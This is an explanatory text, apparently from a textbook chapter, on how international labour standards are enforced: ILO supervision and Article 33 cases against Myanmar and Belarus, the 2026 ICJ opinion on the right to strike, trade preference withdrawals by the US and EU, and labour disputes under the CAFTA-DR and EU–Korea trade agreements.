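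The treaty still had some influence on Britain, since Beauchamp traced the 1908 bill to the Berne conference. It probably did more for exporters such as Belgium. A country could protect its match makers at home by banning imports, but they could compete safely abroad only if other countries acted too. Even for exporters, the treaty's effect is hard to separate from the effects of the ILO's campaign and of national bans that were closing export markets anyway.

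## What can the International Labour Organization do without sanctions?

The phosphorus convention put pressure on outsiders because its members closed their markets to poisonous matches. A state that ratifies an ILO convention promises to follow it at home, but may keep buying from states that don't follow it. Under the ILO's 1919 constitution, a commission of inquiry could name "measures of an economic character" for other members to take against a government that broke its promises. No commission ever did so, and members removed the clause in 1946. Its replacement, Article 33, lets the ILO ask its members to act but doesn't oblige them to.

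### How a convention is made

Each of the ILO's 187 member states sends four delegates to the annual International Labour Conference: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. They vote individually, so a country's worker delegate can vote against its government delegates. A Governing Body of 28 government, 14 employer and 14 worker members sets the agenda and oversees supervision. The ILO had adopted 192 conventions by May 2026, according to the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026).

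The 193rd followed within weeks and covers platform work, in which an app or website assigns jobs such as deliveries, taxi rides and data labelling. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls its adoption a major step for millions of workers. The Governing Body put the subject on the agenda in 2023, and delegates negotiated the text in 2025 and 2026. On June 12, 2026, they adopted it by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, well above the required two-thirds majority. The convention requires governments to make sure that platform workers are correctly classified, based mainly on how they work and are paid. As Human Rights Watch explains, some protections, including bargaining rights and safe conditions, apply even to workers who are not employees.

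The vote did not bind any government to the convention. Each government must bring a new convention before its parliament or another competent authority, normally within a year, but does not have to ratify it. Conventions usually take effect a year after two states have ratified them, so this one is unlikely to bind any state before the middle of 2027.

### Reports and complaints

States that ratify a convention must report on how they apply it. For the groups of conventions that include the fundamental ones, governments send a partial report every three years, alternating with a full one every six, as the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026) explains. Twenty independent experts review the reports, along with comments from unions and employers. They send a government a "direct request" when they need information or have a technical question,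 and publish an "observation" when they find a serious problem. At the annual Conference, a committee of government, employer and worker delegates then picks some of these observations to discuss with the governments concerned.

A union or another government that does not want to wait for this cycle can use one of several complaint procedures:

| Procedure | Who can start it | Who examines it | Strongest result |
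|---|---|---|---|
| Representation (Article 24) | A union or employers' organization | A committee of Governing Body members | Published findings |
| Freedom of association complaint | Usually a union or employers' organization | The 18-member Committee on Freedom of Association | Recommendations, on which the government may have to report |
| Complaint (Article 26) | Another state that has ratified the convention, a Conference delegate or the Governing Body | A commission of inquiry, if the Governing Body appoints one | Recommendations, which the government can accept or refer to the International Court of Justice |
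| Article 33 | The Governing Body, once a government has failed to carry out a commission's recommendations | The Conference | A request that members act |

Only the freedom of association procedure covers countries that have not ratified the relevant conventions.

The Governing Body can also keep pressure on a government by delaying a commission of inquiry. Worker delegates filed a complaint against Bangladesh in 2019 about labor inspection and union rights. The government agreed to a road map of reforms and has since adopted an ordinance amending its labor law. In spring 2026 the Governing Body noted this progress and postponed its decision on further action until March 2027 or later. The threat of an inquiry may work better than an inquiry itself, because the government can still avoid one by making changes.

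### Forced labor in Myanmar

One complaint about Myanmar went through nearly every stage. The country, then called Burma, ratified the ILO's main forced labor convention in 1955, but two colonial laws from 1907 still let local officials force villagers to work. The experts criticized these laws for about three decades. In 1993 an international union confederation filed a representation about the army forcing villagers to carry its supplies. A Governing Body committee upheld it the next year, and the Conference committee singled Myanmar out in 1995 and 1996.

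In June 1996, 25 worker delegates filed an Article 26 complaint, and the Governing Body appointed a three-member commission of inquiry. Myanmar's government refused to let the commission in, so its members interviewed people who had fled to neighboring countries. Their report, *Forced labour in Myanmar (Burma)* (1998), found widespread and systematic forced labor on roads, railways and army camps, and in carrying supplies. The commission told the government to change the 1907 laws, stop the practice and punish the officials responsible.

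Myanmar's government did little, and in June 2000 the Conference used Article 33 for the first time. It asked governments, employers and unions to review their relations with Myanmar and make sure that these did not help forced labor continue. Sixteen governments voted against the resolution, according to ITUC-Asia Pacific's *Why democracy in Myanmar demands an Article 33 Resolution* (2025).

The measures were due to take effect on November 30, 2000. A month earlier, the government issued an order that made forced labor a crime. In 2002 it let the ILO station a liaison officer in the country, but it kept prosecuting some people who complained. A 2007 agreement set up a complaints procedure and protected those who used it. Some families got underage sons released from the army through this procedure. After a nominally civilian government took over in 2011, Myanmar legalized unions and replaced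 the 1907 laws. In March 2012 it agreed to a plan to end forced labor by 2015. The Conference lifted or suspended most of its measures that June and ended the rest a year later, although forced labor had not disappeared.

The timing of the order in 2000 suggests that Myanmar's government took the ILO's deadline seriously. The later changes are harder to credit to the ILO, because the European Union had withdrawn Myanmar's trade preferences in 1997 and the United States banned imports from Myanmar in 2003. The generals also had domestic reasons to open up. But the American law cited the ILO's resolution as one reason for the ban, so some of the outside pressure drew on the ILO's work.

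### After the 2021 coup

Myanmar's army seized power again in February 2021. Union Aid Abroad's *We don't have the arms, but we have the hearts* (2026) describes how the military has since jailed trade unionists, driven them into hiding or exile, and stripped some of them of their citizenship. The ILO's Governing Body set up a new commission of inquiry in March 2022. That June, the Conference committee insisted that the military let the commission into the country, according to Scoop's *Key Outcomes Of ILO Conference*, but the commission again had to work from outside. Its 2023 report found far-reaching violations of the conventions on forced labor and freedom of association.

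On June 5, 2025, the Conference used Article 33 against Myanmar for the second time, adopting the resolution by consensus. Fortify Rights' *International Labour Organization governing body adopts landmark measures to address abuses* (2025) called on states to carry out the measures in full. The military called the resolution "politically motivated" (The Star, *Myanmar junta says UN labour resolution politically motivated*, 2025). The Myanmar Digital Newspaper published the argument that outside pressure would threaten ordinary workers' jobs and regular income.

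In spring 2026 the Governing Body noted that the military had freed some detained unionists, but found no credible progress on the commission's recommendations. The European Union supports full implementation of the resolution (EEAS, *ILO Governing Body 356th session EU statement*), yet it has kept Myanmar's trade preferences. IndustriALL (2026), a global union federation that wants the preferences withdrawn, reports that 54 percent of Myanmar's clothing exports go to the EU. About 450,000 people work in the industry, and most earn less than $100 a month. All foreign currency entering the country must be exchanged within 24 hours at a rate that favors the military, so export orders help fund it.

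Some clothing brands still buy from Myanmar, where labor is cheap. H&M and the owner of Zara said in 2023 that they would gradually leave, but that was two years before the resolution.

Article 33 contains no penalty of its own, and the US-ASEAN Business Council describes the possible responses under it as non-binding. In the two-country game, the unsafe country changes its policy only if the penalty *p* is large enough. Under Article 33, other governments and companies choose how large *p* is. Each of them would bear some of the cost of acting, and if one company withdraws its orders, another may replace them. Governments can also disagree with the resolution, and Russia and several others objected to the proceedings at the June 2026 Conference.

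The ILO controls who attends its meetings. Myanmar's government had no accredited delegation at the 2026 Conference, and in September Radio Free Asia (2026) reported that it cared enough to ask other Southeast Asian governments to help it return. Phyo Sandar Soe, an official of the Confederation of Trade Unions Myanmar, sits on the Governing Body. Her confederation has filed a new complaint, partly about a rule that makes migrants send home a quarter of their wages. The ILO is due to discuss it in February 2027, according to *Myanmar labour union files ILO complaint over junta's tax and remittance demands* (Aung Naing, 2026).

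Belarus is the only other country to face Article 33. A commission of inquiry reported on its suppression of independent unions in 2004, but the Conference did not invoke the article until June 2023, long after the EU had withdrawn the country's trade preferences. Belarus has since freed Aliaksandr Yarashuk, a union leader who was also a member of the Governing Body, in a prisoner release that American diplomats helped negotiate. In spring 2026 the ILO was still asking the government to return his passport, resume his pension payments and admit a humanitarian mission.

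### Duties that come with membership

Governments can avoid most of these procedures by not ratifying. The United States, for example, has not ratified Convention No. 87, the ILO's main treaty on freedom of association. The ILO tried to narrow that gap with its 1998 Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work. Under it, every member has a duty to respect, promote and realize the fundamental rights simply because it belongs to the ILO. Members that have not ratified the related conventions report each year on their progress and the obstacles they face, and the ILO offers help. The declaration also opposes using labor standards for protectionism, which made it easier for poorer countries to accept.

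When the Conference added a safe and healthy working environment to the list in 2022, it also made two safety conventions fundamental, bringing the total to ten. The older of the two, Convention No. 155, requires governments to have a coherent national safety policy, enforce their safety laws through inspection, and protect workers who leave a dangerous job. It leaves details such as staircase widths to each country.

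The new status has not made the convention enforceable against countries that have not ratified it. In November 2025 the Governing Body considered a complaint that Saudi Arabia had broken five conventions. It accepted the parts on forced labor, wages and discrimination, but rejected those on migrant workers and safety (Convention No. 155) because Saudi Arabia had not ratified those two conventions.

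### The dispute over strikes

Convention No. 87 dates from 1948 and does not mention strikes. The ILO's experts gradually read a right to strike into it, and stated that view fully in 1992. Employers' representatives had begun to object in 1989, arguing that the experts had no authority to interpret conventions. In 2012 they refused to discuss any case that involved the convention or strikes, and the Conference committee examined no violations on any subject that year. The committee has since left strikes out of its conclusions on individual cases.

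In November 2023 the Governing Body asked the International Court of Justice whether the convention protects the right to strike. On May 21, 2026, the Court ruled by ten votes to four that it does. The convention lets workers' organizations arrange their own "activities" to defend their members' interests, and the Court found that a strike fits the ordinary meaning of that word. Most states that had ratified the convention accepted the experts' reading, but enough disagreed that the Court could not treat it as settled among them. The Court found further support in two United Nations human rights treaties and in regional agreements. The records of the original negotiations were inconclusive.

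The opinion is not binding, as Dawn's *UN court rules right to strike protected in ILO treaty* (2026) notes, and the judges did not define the right's content or limits. The unions had first proposed a second question, on whether the experts could set those limits, but it was dropped before the Governing Body voted. Employers can therefore still contest the experts' view on, for example, whether a government may ban strikes in its ports. A lawyers' blog, Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), calls the opinion a turning point but probably not the end of the debate. Even some who welcome the answer dispute how the Court reached it, including Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*

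### Does ratification change practice?

The effect of ratification is hard to measure because governments choose whether to ratify. Even conventions that have no effect can look effective, because countries that already treat their workers well can ratify them without changing much. They can also look useless or harmful, because countries with bad records may ratify them to quiet critics.

Peksen and Blanton (2017) found in *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights* that countries that had ratified the conventions tended to protect workers' rights less well than those that had not. They argue that a government can win approval by ratifying, face little punishment for ignoring its promise, and use the treaty as cover. This explanation is plausible and a good reason not to count ratifications as progress. But it is difficult to rule out that governments criticized for abuses were more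 likely to ratify.

*The Effect of ILO Minimum Age Conventions on Child Labor and School Attendance* (Boockmann 2010) tried to separate the effect of ratification from existing differences between countries. It found little evidence that ratifying the conventions kept children in school or out of work. This suggests that ratification may have little effect, good or bad, at least on child labor.

The ILO's actions after ratification may matter more than ratification itself. In *Compliance without coercion*, Koliev, Sommerer and Tallberg (2021) studied the ILO's published reports on violations and found that respect for labor rights tended to improve afterwards, with lasting effects. The reports may not have caused all of this improvement, because the ILO's experts tend to criticize governments when conditions are unusually bad, and some of those conditions might have improved anyway.

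The ILO counts "cases of progress", in which a government changed its law or practice after the experts had commented. *Rules of the game*, which the ILO published in 2019, reports nearly 3,000 since 1964. Many of these were changes in law, which are easier to verify than changes in a factory. Davies and Vadlamannati found that countries followed one another more clearly in weakening enforcement than in weakening laws, which is a reason to be wary of such a count.

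### Paying for supervision

Supervision without sanctions still costs money. The United States is supposed to pay 22 percent of the ILO's budget, but by May 29, 2026, it owed 257 million Swiss francs ($328 million) for that year and the two before. The ILO froze the appointment of an American to a senior post, according to The Star's *UN labour agency freezes US official's appointment over unpaid dues* (2026). A staff member said the organization would take emergency measures if members had not paid by September, and that it could cut 120 jobs by January 2027.

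Other countries were behind on their dues too. In The Jakarta Post's *ILO wracked by unprecedented crisis* (2025), the ILO's director-general, Gilbert Houngbo, said unpaid dues totaled nearly a third of the budget. By then, the ILO had prepared for a shortfall of up to 20 percent in 2026 and 2027. BusinessWorld's *ILO could face job losses if US does not pay dues* (2025) reports that the ILO's draft savings plan included moving staff out of Geneva and renting out two floors of its headquarters.

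Supervision costs little by comparison. The Governing Body appointed a commission of inquiry on Nicaragua in June 2025. In spring 2026 it approved a budget of $810,244 for the inquiry and told the commission to start work without delay. At the same session it decided how the ILO would monitor violations in Myanmar, with conditions on how the work would be financed.

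## Does withdrawing trade preferences change how governments treat workers?

An importing government can penalize another government for mistreating workers by withdrawing trade preferences on its own, whereas the ILO can only ask its members to impose penalties. World trade rules normally require a country to charge the same tariff on a product whichever member it comes from, but since 1971 an exception has let rich countries charge lower tariffs on goods from developing ones. Such a program is called a Generalized System of Preferences (GSP). Several rich countries have one, but only the United States and the European Union attach policy conditions, according to Portela.

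When a country withdraws a trade preference, exporters can still sell there but have to pay the ordinary tariff, which for clothing can be enough to lose an order. *How will EU Trade Curb Affect Cambodia's Apparel Industry?* (Sheng Lu Fashion, 2020) reports that the EU's ordinary tariff on clothing averaged 11.5 percent in 2019. At that rate, the tariff on David Hasanat's 77-cent T-shirt would be about 9 cents, more than his 7-cent profit.

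### Why a threat can achieve more than a withdrawal

Suppose a country's trade preferences are worth 30 to its government, and a labor reform would mean a loss of 20, perhaps in support from factory owners. If the government is sure it will lose the preferences by refusing, it will reform. If it sees only an even chance of losing them, it expects to lose 15 by refusing, which is less than 20, so it does nothing. The threat works only if the government thinks withdrawal is more than two-thirds likely. After a withdrawal, the importing country can still offer to restore the preferences, but the offer may be worth less than 30 because some buyers may have left for good.

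In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) argued that a government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should concede before they start. Most successes should therefore come when sanctions are only threatened, and data on sanctions with economic or regulatory aims fit this prediction. In *How effective is trade conditionality?*, Mangini (2024) found that some governments act even earlier, changing their policies to protect their preferences before anyone threatens them directly. A list of countries that lost their preferences therefore leaves out many of the successes.

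### The American labor condition

Congress added a labor condition to the American Generalized System of Preferences (GSP) in 1984. *Labor Rights in the Generalized System of Preferences* (Compa and Vogt 2001) describes the bargaining, in which Compa took part. The first draft banned discrimination and required the president to suspend preferences for any country that systematically violated workers' rights. President Reagan's officials objected, partly because some oil-producing allies discriminated against women and non-Muslims. The final law dropped the ban on discrimination and required only that a country be "taking steps" to protect workers' rights, without defining how many steps were enough. The rights it covered were organizing and bargaining, freedom from forced labor, a minimum working age, and acceptable wages, hours and safety.

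Unions, human rights groups and other interested parties could petition to have a country reviewed. A committee of officials from several departments chose which petitions to accept, then held hearings. The president could suspend the country with 60 days' notice, or the committee could close the case or keep it open for another year. Suttner (2023), in *Issue Linkage and Trade Policy Uncertainty*, counts 110 country reviews between 1985 and 2020, 67 of them about workers' rights. About a fifth of the 110 ended with the country losing some or all of its preferences.

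Chile was one of the first countries to lose its US trade preferences. American unions, with the approval of independent Chilean unions, petitioned for the suspension in 1986 over the murder and torture of union activists under General Pinochet. It took effect in February 1988. Business owners who had been comfortable with the dictatorship now saw it as a threat to their exports, and some joined the calls for democracy. Chileans voted Pinochet out that October, and the United States restored the preferences in 1991. Compa and Vogt think that the suspension helped but was not decisive.

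Guatemala, where abuses were arguably worse, never lost its preferences, although the United States kept it under review for years. The International Labor Rights Forum, an advocacy group that filed many of the petitions, says the pressure this review put on Guatemala's labor ministry helped workers in a campaign against the clothing company PVH. But the company acted because of the campaign, and the government failed to enforce its own law.

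### Which petitions succeeded?

Critics in poorer countries suspected that the labor condition was disguised protectionism. Hafner-Burton, Mosley and Galantucci (2018), in *Protecting Workers Abroad and Industries at Home*, tested this with data from 1986 to 2012. Countries with severe violations were over four times as likely to be under suspension as countries with mild ones. The United States was no more likely to punish violators whose exports competed with sensitive American industries, but it was more likely to suspend countries that disagreed with it at the United Nations.

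*Politicized Trade* (Gassebner and Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan, 2017) found that countries that voted with the United States were as likely as others to be investigated, but less likely to lose their preferences. In 1992, for example, Syria was under suspension, while Guatemala and El Salvador were only under review. Yet Syria scored 0.79 on an index of freedom from forced labor that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.41 for Guatemala and 0.46 for El Salvador.

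Favoritism may not be the whole explanation. In *Enforcing International Labor Law with Trade Incentives*, Lyall (2025) matched 53 American cases with changes in labor conditions. About half of the cases coincided with improvements in independent union membership, freedom from forced labor and equality at work. Lyall also compared these results with what would probably have happened without the cases, and the comparison suggests that the cases caused some of the gains. The best predictor of success was whether the country was an American ally, which mattered more than its dependence on the preferences. Some allies may therefore have kept their preferences because they made changes in time, although that does not explain the difference between Syria and Guatemala.

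In Indonesia, an American threat in 1994 to withdraw trade preferences led the government to raise the legal minimum wage. Fontagné and Limardi found that activism by workers' rights groups in the country then helped push employers to raise actual pay toward the new minimum.

A review can hurt exporters even if their country keeps its preferences. Suttner studied 22 reviews that began between 2003 and 2019, including some about matters other than labor. American imports of the goods that could lose preferences fell by 8.5 percent, although tariffs had not changed. This was about a quarter of the effect of an actual withdrawal. Such losses give a government another reason to settle quickly, but exporters and their workers bear them before anyone has decided whether the government is at fault.

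The United States can no longer threaten most countries with the loss of trade preferences. In October 2020 it renewed duty-free access for Georgia and Uzbekistan, citing better protection of workers' rights, according to Tobin and Busch's *Developing Countries' Utilization of GSP*. Congress let the Generalized System of Preferences (GSP) expire that December 31 and has not renewed it, so importers have since had to pay ordinary tariffs regardless of how the exporting country treats its workers. In early 2026 Congress renewed a separate program for sub-Saharan Africa, which has its own labor condition and also covers the GSP products, according to USTR's *Statement from Ambassador Jamieson Greer on the Reauthorization of the African Growth*.

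### Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

In June 2013, the United States suspended Bangladesh's trade preferences in response to a 2007 union petition. The suspension embarrassed the government but cost the clothing industry almost nothing, because the American scheme did not cover Bangladesh's garments. The EU had much more leverage. Garments made up about 90 percent of its imports from Bangladesh, and Everything But Arms, its scheme for the poorest countries, removed tariffs on everything except weapons.

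The EU chose to negotiate, and in July 2013 it agreed a Sustainability Compact with Bangladesh, with support from the ILO. Bangladesh promised to reform its labor law, register unions, increase its inspectors to 800 and make factories safer. Vogt, who worked for the Solidarity Center, a labor rights group, reviewed the results in *The Bangladesh Sustainability Compact* (2017). The government registered many new unions at first, but by early 2015 it was routinely refusing them again. Of 860 applications between 2010 and 2017, it granted 424 and rejected 417. Applications fell from 392 in 2014 to 130 in 2016. The government's own safety program had approved only 5 of 300 factory repair plans by March 2016, while factories were making repairs under a separate agreement between brands and unions.

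Vogt argues that Bangladesh ignored the Compact because it expected no penalty. European brands had reminded the EU's trade commissioner that tariffs would raise their costs. EU officials had also decided to investigate only if the ILO's Conference committee singled out a country for criticism in its report two years in a row. The committee needs its employer members to agree, so employers could block an EU investigation. They agreed to single out Bangladesh in 2016 but refused in 2017.

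In December 2016 garment workers near Dhaka went on strike for higher pay. Police arrested at least 34 union leaders and activists, and factories dismissed, suspended or forced out more than 1,600 workers. The following March the EU warned in writing that Bangladesh could lose its trade preferences. Before a meeting in May, the government withdrew a draft law that would have kept unions out of its export zones, and in June it promised to amend its labor laws that year. It also adopted new procedures for registering unions, but officials went on rejecting applications arbitrarily. The clearer threat quickly led to promises and new procedures but did not settle the dispute, and worker delegates took their complaint to the ILO in 2019.

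### Cambodia loses part of its preferences

The EU carried out its threat against Cambodia. In February 2019 it began a formal procedure over four treaties, two on human rights and two on union rights. According to Tanaka (2021), in *The European Union's Withdrawal of Trade Preferences for Cambodia*, the EU found that Cambodia's courts had dissolved the main opposition party before the 2018 election and that 5,007 of the party's local councilors had lost their seats. The government had also closed newspapers and radio stations and restricted civil society groups. The EU also cited criminal cases against union leaders and the unsolved murders of others, but its main reasons for the withdrawal were political.

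The EU's partial withdrawal of Cambodia's trade preferences took effect on August 12, 2020, and was the first under Everything But Arms, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Why Cambodia?*. It covered sugar, travel goods, and some clothes and shoes, worth about €1 billion a year, or a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the EU. The EU limited the withdrawal partly to protect workers. The new tariffs averaged 12 percent on the affected knitted clothes, 10.9 percent on woven clothes and 6.4 percent on shoes. At 2019 volumes, they come to roughly €84 million a year.

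Tanaka compared the affected clothes and shoes with Cambodian ones that stayed duty-free, to separate the effect of the tariffs from that of the pandemic. In July 2020, as exporters rushed to beat the deadline, EU imports of the affected goods were 33.6 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. From August until the data end in March 2021, they were 33.6 percent lower. The drop was clear for clothes but not for shoes. If factories switched to duty-free items, the comparison overstates the loss, because sales of those items would have risen as sales of the others fell.

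The effect on jobs is much less clear. By September 2020, 450 garment factories had suspended work, affecting more than 150,000 people, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cambodia* (2020). But the pandemic had cut orders everywhere, and most of Cambodia's clothing exports to the EU were still duty-free. CNV Internationaal's *Cambodia's Garment Sector in Transformation* concluded in 2021 that it was too early to measure the effect of the withdrawal.

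Cambodia's government did not give in. Before the tariffs began, Prime Minister Hun Sen asked China to keep supporting Chinese investors in Cambodia and to buy more Cambodian goods, according to Fibre2Fashion's *Cambodia prepares to face upshot of partial EBA withdrawal*. His government also prepared for trade talks with South Korea. In 2023 the authorities kept the main remaining opposition party off the ballot.

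The EU had withdrawn preferences over labor rights twice before:

| Country | Main reason | Effect on trade | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, 1997 | Forced labor | Little visible effect on total exports | Banned forced labor in 2000, just before the ILO's deadline; replaced the old laws after 2011 |
| Belarus, 2007 | Suppression of unions | EU imports of affected goods fell by 25 to 27 percent | Had still not complied when the ILO invoked Article 33 in 2023 |
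| Cambodia, 2020 | Suppression of the opposition, press and civil society | EU imports of affected clothes and shoes fell by about a third | Looked for other markets and kept excluding the opposition |

None of these governments changed course soon after losing its preferences. Each faced a demand that could weaken its hold on power. In the earlier example, a government that expects to lose 100 from reform, instead of 20, will refuse even if it is certain to lose preferences worth 30. Indonesia's government, by contrast, could raise the minimum wage without risking its survival.

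### Should workers pay for their government's conduct?

The main objection to withdrawing trade preferences is that it can hurt workers for what their government did. Cambodia's garment workers, for example, risked losing shifts because the government had dissolved the opposition party. The tariffs fall on the industry that gives many poor people their best available job, while the officials responsible stay in office. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *GSP and GSP Conditionality under the Trump Administration* (2020) objects to making preferences conditional at all, because the conditions can undermine the development that preferences are meant to promote.

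Supporters of withdrawal reply that a threat never carried out loses its force. Bangladesh's experience partly supports this argument, since its government took back concessions once it saw that orders were safe. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of foreign aid and sanctions, reviews research showing that threats work best when they are credible and costly. On this view, the harm to Cambodian workers may be justified if it makes other governments treat their own workers better. Mangini's finding makes that plausible, but it does not show that the Cambodian withdrawal had this effect. Without such evidence, the benefit to workers elsewhere is speculative, whereas Cambodia did lose orders.

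The objection that withdrawal harms workers has less force when the workers want the pressure, as independent unions in Chile did, and when the government could realistically be expected to give in. Limiting the withdrawal to a fifth of exports reduces both the harm to workers and the penalty for the government.

### The EU's new rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1395* (2026), dated June 17, 2026, revises the EU's trade preference scheme from January 1, 2027. It keeps the existing types of preferences but requires countries to respect more international conventions. It also adds an urgent withdrawal procedure for serious and systemic violations, as the European Commission (2026) explains. The Cambodian case took eighteen months from its opening to the first tariffs, so a faster procedure could make threats to withdraw preferences more believable. It would not have helped in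 Bangladesh, where the EU was unwilling to open a case.

The new rules also let the EU withdraw preferences from countries that do not take back their citizens who are in the EU illegally. *Linking Trade and Migration* (Crynen 2026) describes this as the first explicit link between the EU's trade preferences and migration. EU officials can use the same preferences to bargain for cooperation on migration as well as for labor rights. If they behave as American officials did with allies, they may go easier on a government that suppresses unions but cooperates on migration.

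## Why have labor chapters in trade agreements seldom been enforced, and what changed in Mexico?

The EU had granted Cambodia's trade preferences unilaterally, so it could withdraw them without Cambodia's agreement. In a free trade agreement, each country lowers its tariffs in return for something from the other, so neither can raise them again just because it disapproves of how the other's factories treat workers. The two sides have to agree in advance on what counts as mistreatment, who decides whether it happened and what the penalty will be. Many governments have written such rules into a labor chapter but rarely used them. When a panel ruled against South Korea in January 2021, only one earlier labor dispute under a free trade agreement had ended in a ruling, according to IISD's *The “trade-related” conundrum of the EU–Korea FTA Expert Panel* (2021).

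### The clause the WTO never adopted

In the 1990s the United States and some other rich countries wanted the World Trade Organization (WTO) to adopt a social clause, a rule making market access depend on how workers are treated. The WTO sets the basic rules of trade for most of the world, so the clause would have applied to nearly every exporter. It would have covered country C in the two-country game, leaving buyers few places to move their orders.

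Many developing countries opposed a social clause. *Not That Assertive* (Nissen 2022) describes two objections. The clause looked patronizing or even neo-colonial, since rich countries would be judging poor ones. It also looked like disguised protectionism, as the American labor condition had to its critics. At the WTO's meeting in Singapore in December 1996, ministers referred labor standards to the ILO, which could not impose sanctions. They also declared that nobody should use such standards for protectionism or question countries' comparative advantage.

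The United States tried again in Seattle in 1999. During the meeting, President Clinton told a newspaper that he eventually wanted trade sanctions for violations of basic labor rights, which confirmed developing countries' fears. The meeting collapsed, although governments were also divided over farm subsidies and other issues.

The fear of protectionism was reasonable at the time. Hafner-Burton, Mosley and Galantucci's later evidence against it concerned only one American program. A WTO clause would have given every member the same weapon, which would have been most useful to those with large markets. Nissen notes that some developing countries have supported a social clause more recently.

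The WTO decides by consensus, so opponents of a labor clause could block it indefinitely. In talks between two countries, or a handful, a government that wanted access to the American or European market had to weigh a labor clause against the rest of the deal. Domestic politics also favored labor clauses, since Congress had to approve American trade agreements and many Democrats would not vote for one without labor rules. The EU and South Korea turned to smaller agreements when WTO talks stalled in the 2000s. Critics of the EU said it was using these agreements to get around opposition to the social clause at the WTO.

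The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994, dealt with labor only in a side agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026) explains that its full dispute procedure applied to a persistent failure to enforce laws on safety, child labor or minimum wages. The procedure did not cover violations of the right to form a union. Later U.S. trade agreements put labor rules in the main text and made them subject to dispute panels.

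### Seventy-four workers in Guatemala

One of those later agreements, CAFTA-DR, joined the United States with the Dominican Republic and five Central American countries. In April 2008 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and six Guatemalan worker organizations complained to the US Department of Labor that Guatemala was not enforcing its labor laws. Only a government could take the case to a panel, and the US government requested one in August 2011.

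The panel formed in November 2012, and the two governments immediately suspended its work so they could negotiate. Guatemala signed an enforcement plan in April 2013 but failed to carry out key parts of it, according to the International Labor Rights Forum's *Wrong Turn for Workers' Rights*. The United States restarted the case in September 2014, and one of the three arbitrators resigned the following year. The panel ruled in June 2017, nine years after the unions complained.

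Its report, the CAFTA-DR Arbitral Panel's *In the Matter of Guatemala* (2017), turned on a single sentence of the agreement. To win, the United States had to prove four things about the same conduct:

- Guatemala failed to enforce its labor laws effectively.
- It did so through "a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction".
- It did so "in a manner affecting trade" between member countries.
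- It did so after the agreement took effect.

The dispute was mostly about what it means to affect trade. Guatemala argued that prices or trade volumes had to change. The panel rejected this, because an employer that saves money by breaking the law may keep the savings as profit. A foreign competitor may also respond by cutting its own wages, leaving trade flows unchanged even though the violation has done the harm the rule was meant to prevent. In addition, only employers had the cost records needed to trace a price change to a violation, and the panel had no power to demand them.

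The United States argued for a much looser test. It said that failing to enforce the law against any exporter affected trade, because it lowered that exporter's labor costs. The phrase would then exclude only workplaces with no connection to trade, such as government offices. The panel thought this left the phrase with almost no meaning. It chose a test in between, under which a failure affects trade if it gives "some competitive advantage" to an employer that trades with other member countries. A complainant need not measure the advantage precisely, but the advantage must be large enough and last long enough to matter.

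The panel then applied this test to the evidence. *The CAFTA Guatemala Labor Panel Report* (2017) quotes its conclusion that the United States had proved Guatemala failed to enforce court orders at eight worksites, affecting 74 workers. Most of the orders required employers to reinstate workers they had illegally dismissed for union activity.

Avandia, a clothing factory, dismissed all nine leaders of a new union in November 2006, when the union tried to start bargaining. Eight days later, a court ordered the company to reinstate them. After nine months, Avandia had taken back only two, in lower positions, and the court had done nothing to enforce its order. The panel concluded that Avandia had gained a competitive advantage, because its workers were unlikely to organize for a long time.

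It did not reach that conclusion about any of the other seven employers. A second clothing company, Fribo, dismissed 15 union members but took them back about three months after a court order, and the United States offered no evidence of how the delay had affected the union. The United States said that 33 workers had lost their jobs at a third company, Alianza, but it could prove only one case. It had no evidence that Solesa, a rubber producer, exported to member countries. The other four employers were shipping companies at the port of Quetzal.

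The American claim then failed because it did not establish a recurring course of inaction that affected trade. The panel was willing to assume that the eight failures together formed a recurring course, but the United States had not shown that they affected trade as a group. Avandia's case did affect trade, but one case was not a recurring course. The United States also accused Guatemala of inspecting workplaces badly, but most of its evidence concerned events after it requested the panel in August 2011, so the panel could not use that evidence to establish a violation.

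IISD reports that politicians and unions said the ruling made such clauses unworkable. The American government was partly to blame for the ruling and might have won with a better-prepared case. The panel said that statements from organizers about how the dismissals had damaged their unions could have helped to prove an advantage, but the United States supplied none.

The test is still poorly suited to workers' complaints. It follows the competition argument for labor standards almost literally, since a violation counts only if a business gained from it at the expense of its rivals. But how much a company gains has little to do with how badly it treated someone. A large exporter that illegally fires one organizer saves almost nothing on that person's wages. If the firing frightens everyone else away from the union, the company may save a lot because nobody asks for raises, but that saving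 is very hard to prove.

### South Korea and a ruling without a penalty

The EU and South Korea began to apply their trade agreement in 2011. In it, each side promised instead to respect, promote and realize the ILO's fundamental labor rights in law and practice, and to keep working to ratify the related conventions. Korea had belonged to the ILO since 1991 but had not ratified four of the eight conventions then considered fundamental, including the two on union rights.

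In 2014, an advisory group of European unions, businesses and other organizations began asking the European Commission to act. The EU opened formal consultations in December 2018 and asked for a panel in July 2019. Korea replied that its union law had no connection to trade with Europe. The panel held that the promise on fundamental rights did not depend on one. A promise to eliminate all forced labor, for example, could not sensibly apply only to forced labor in export industries. The panel also read "commit" as binding, and held that ILO membership obliged Korea to respect freedom of association even without ratifying the relevant conventions.

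In January 2021 the panel upheld three of the EU's four claims about the union law. The law did not count self-employed, dismissed or unemployed people as workers, did not let them join unions, and required union officials to be members of the union. The EU failed to prove that Korea's procedure for certifying new unions was a violation. The EU also lost its claim about ratification, because the panel found Korea's efforts "less-than-optimal" but sufficient.

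After the EU won, Korea had to make its "best efforts" to follow the panel's recommendations, but the EU could not raise tariffs if Korea didn't. The law firm Reed Smith (2021) warned that the EU could have difficulty getting the ruling carried out if Korea refused or delayed.

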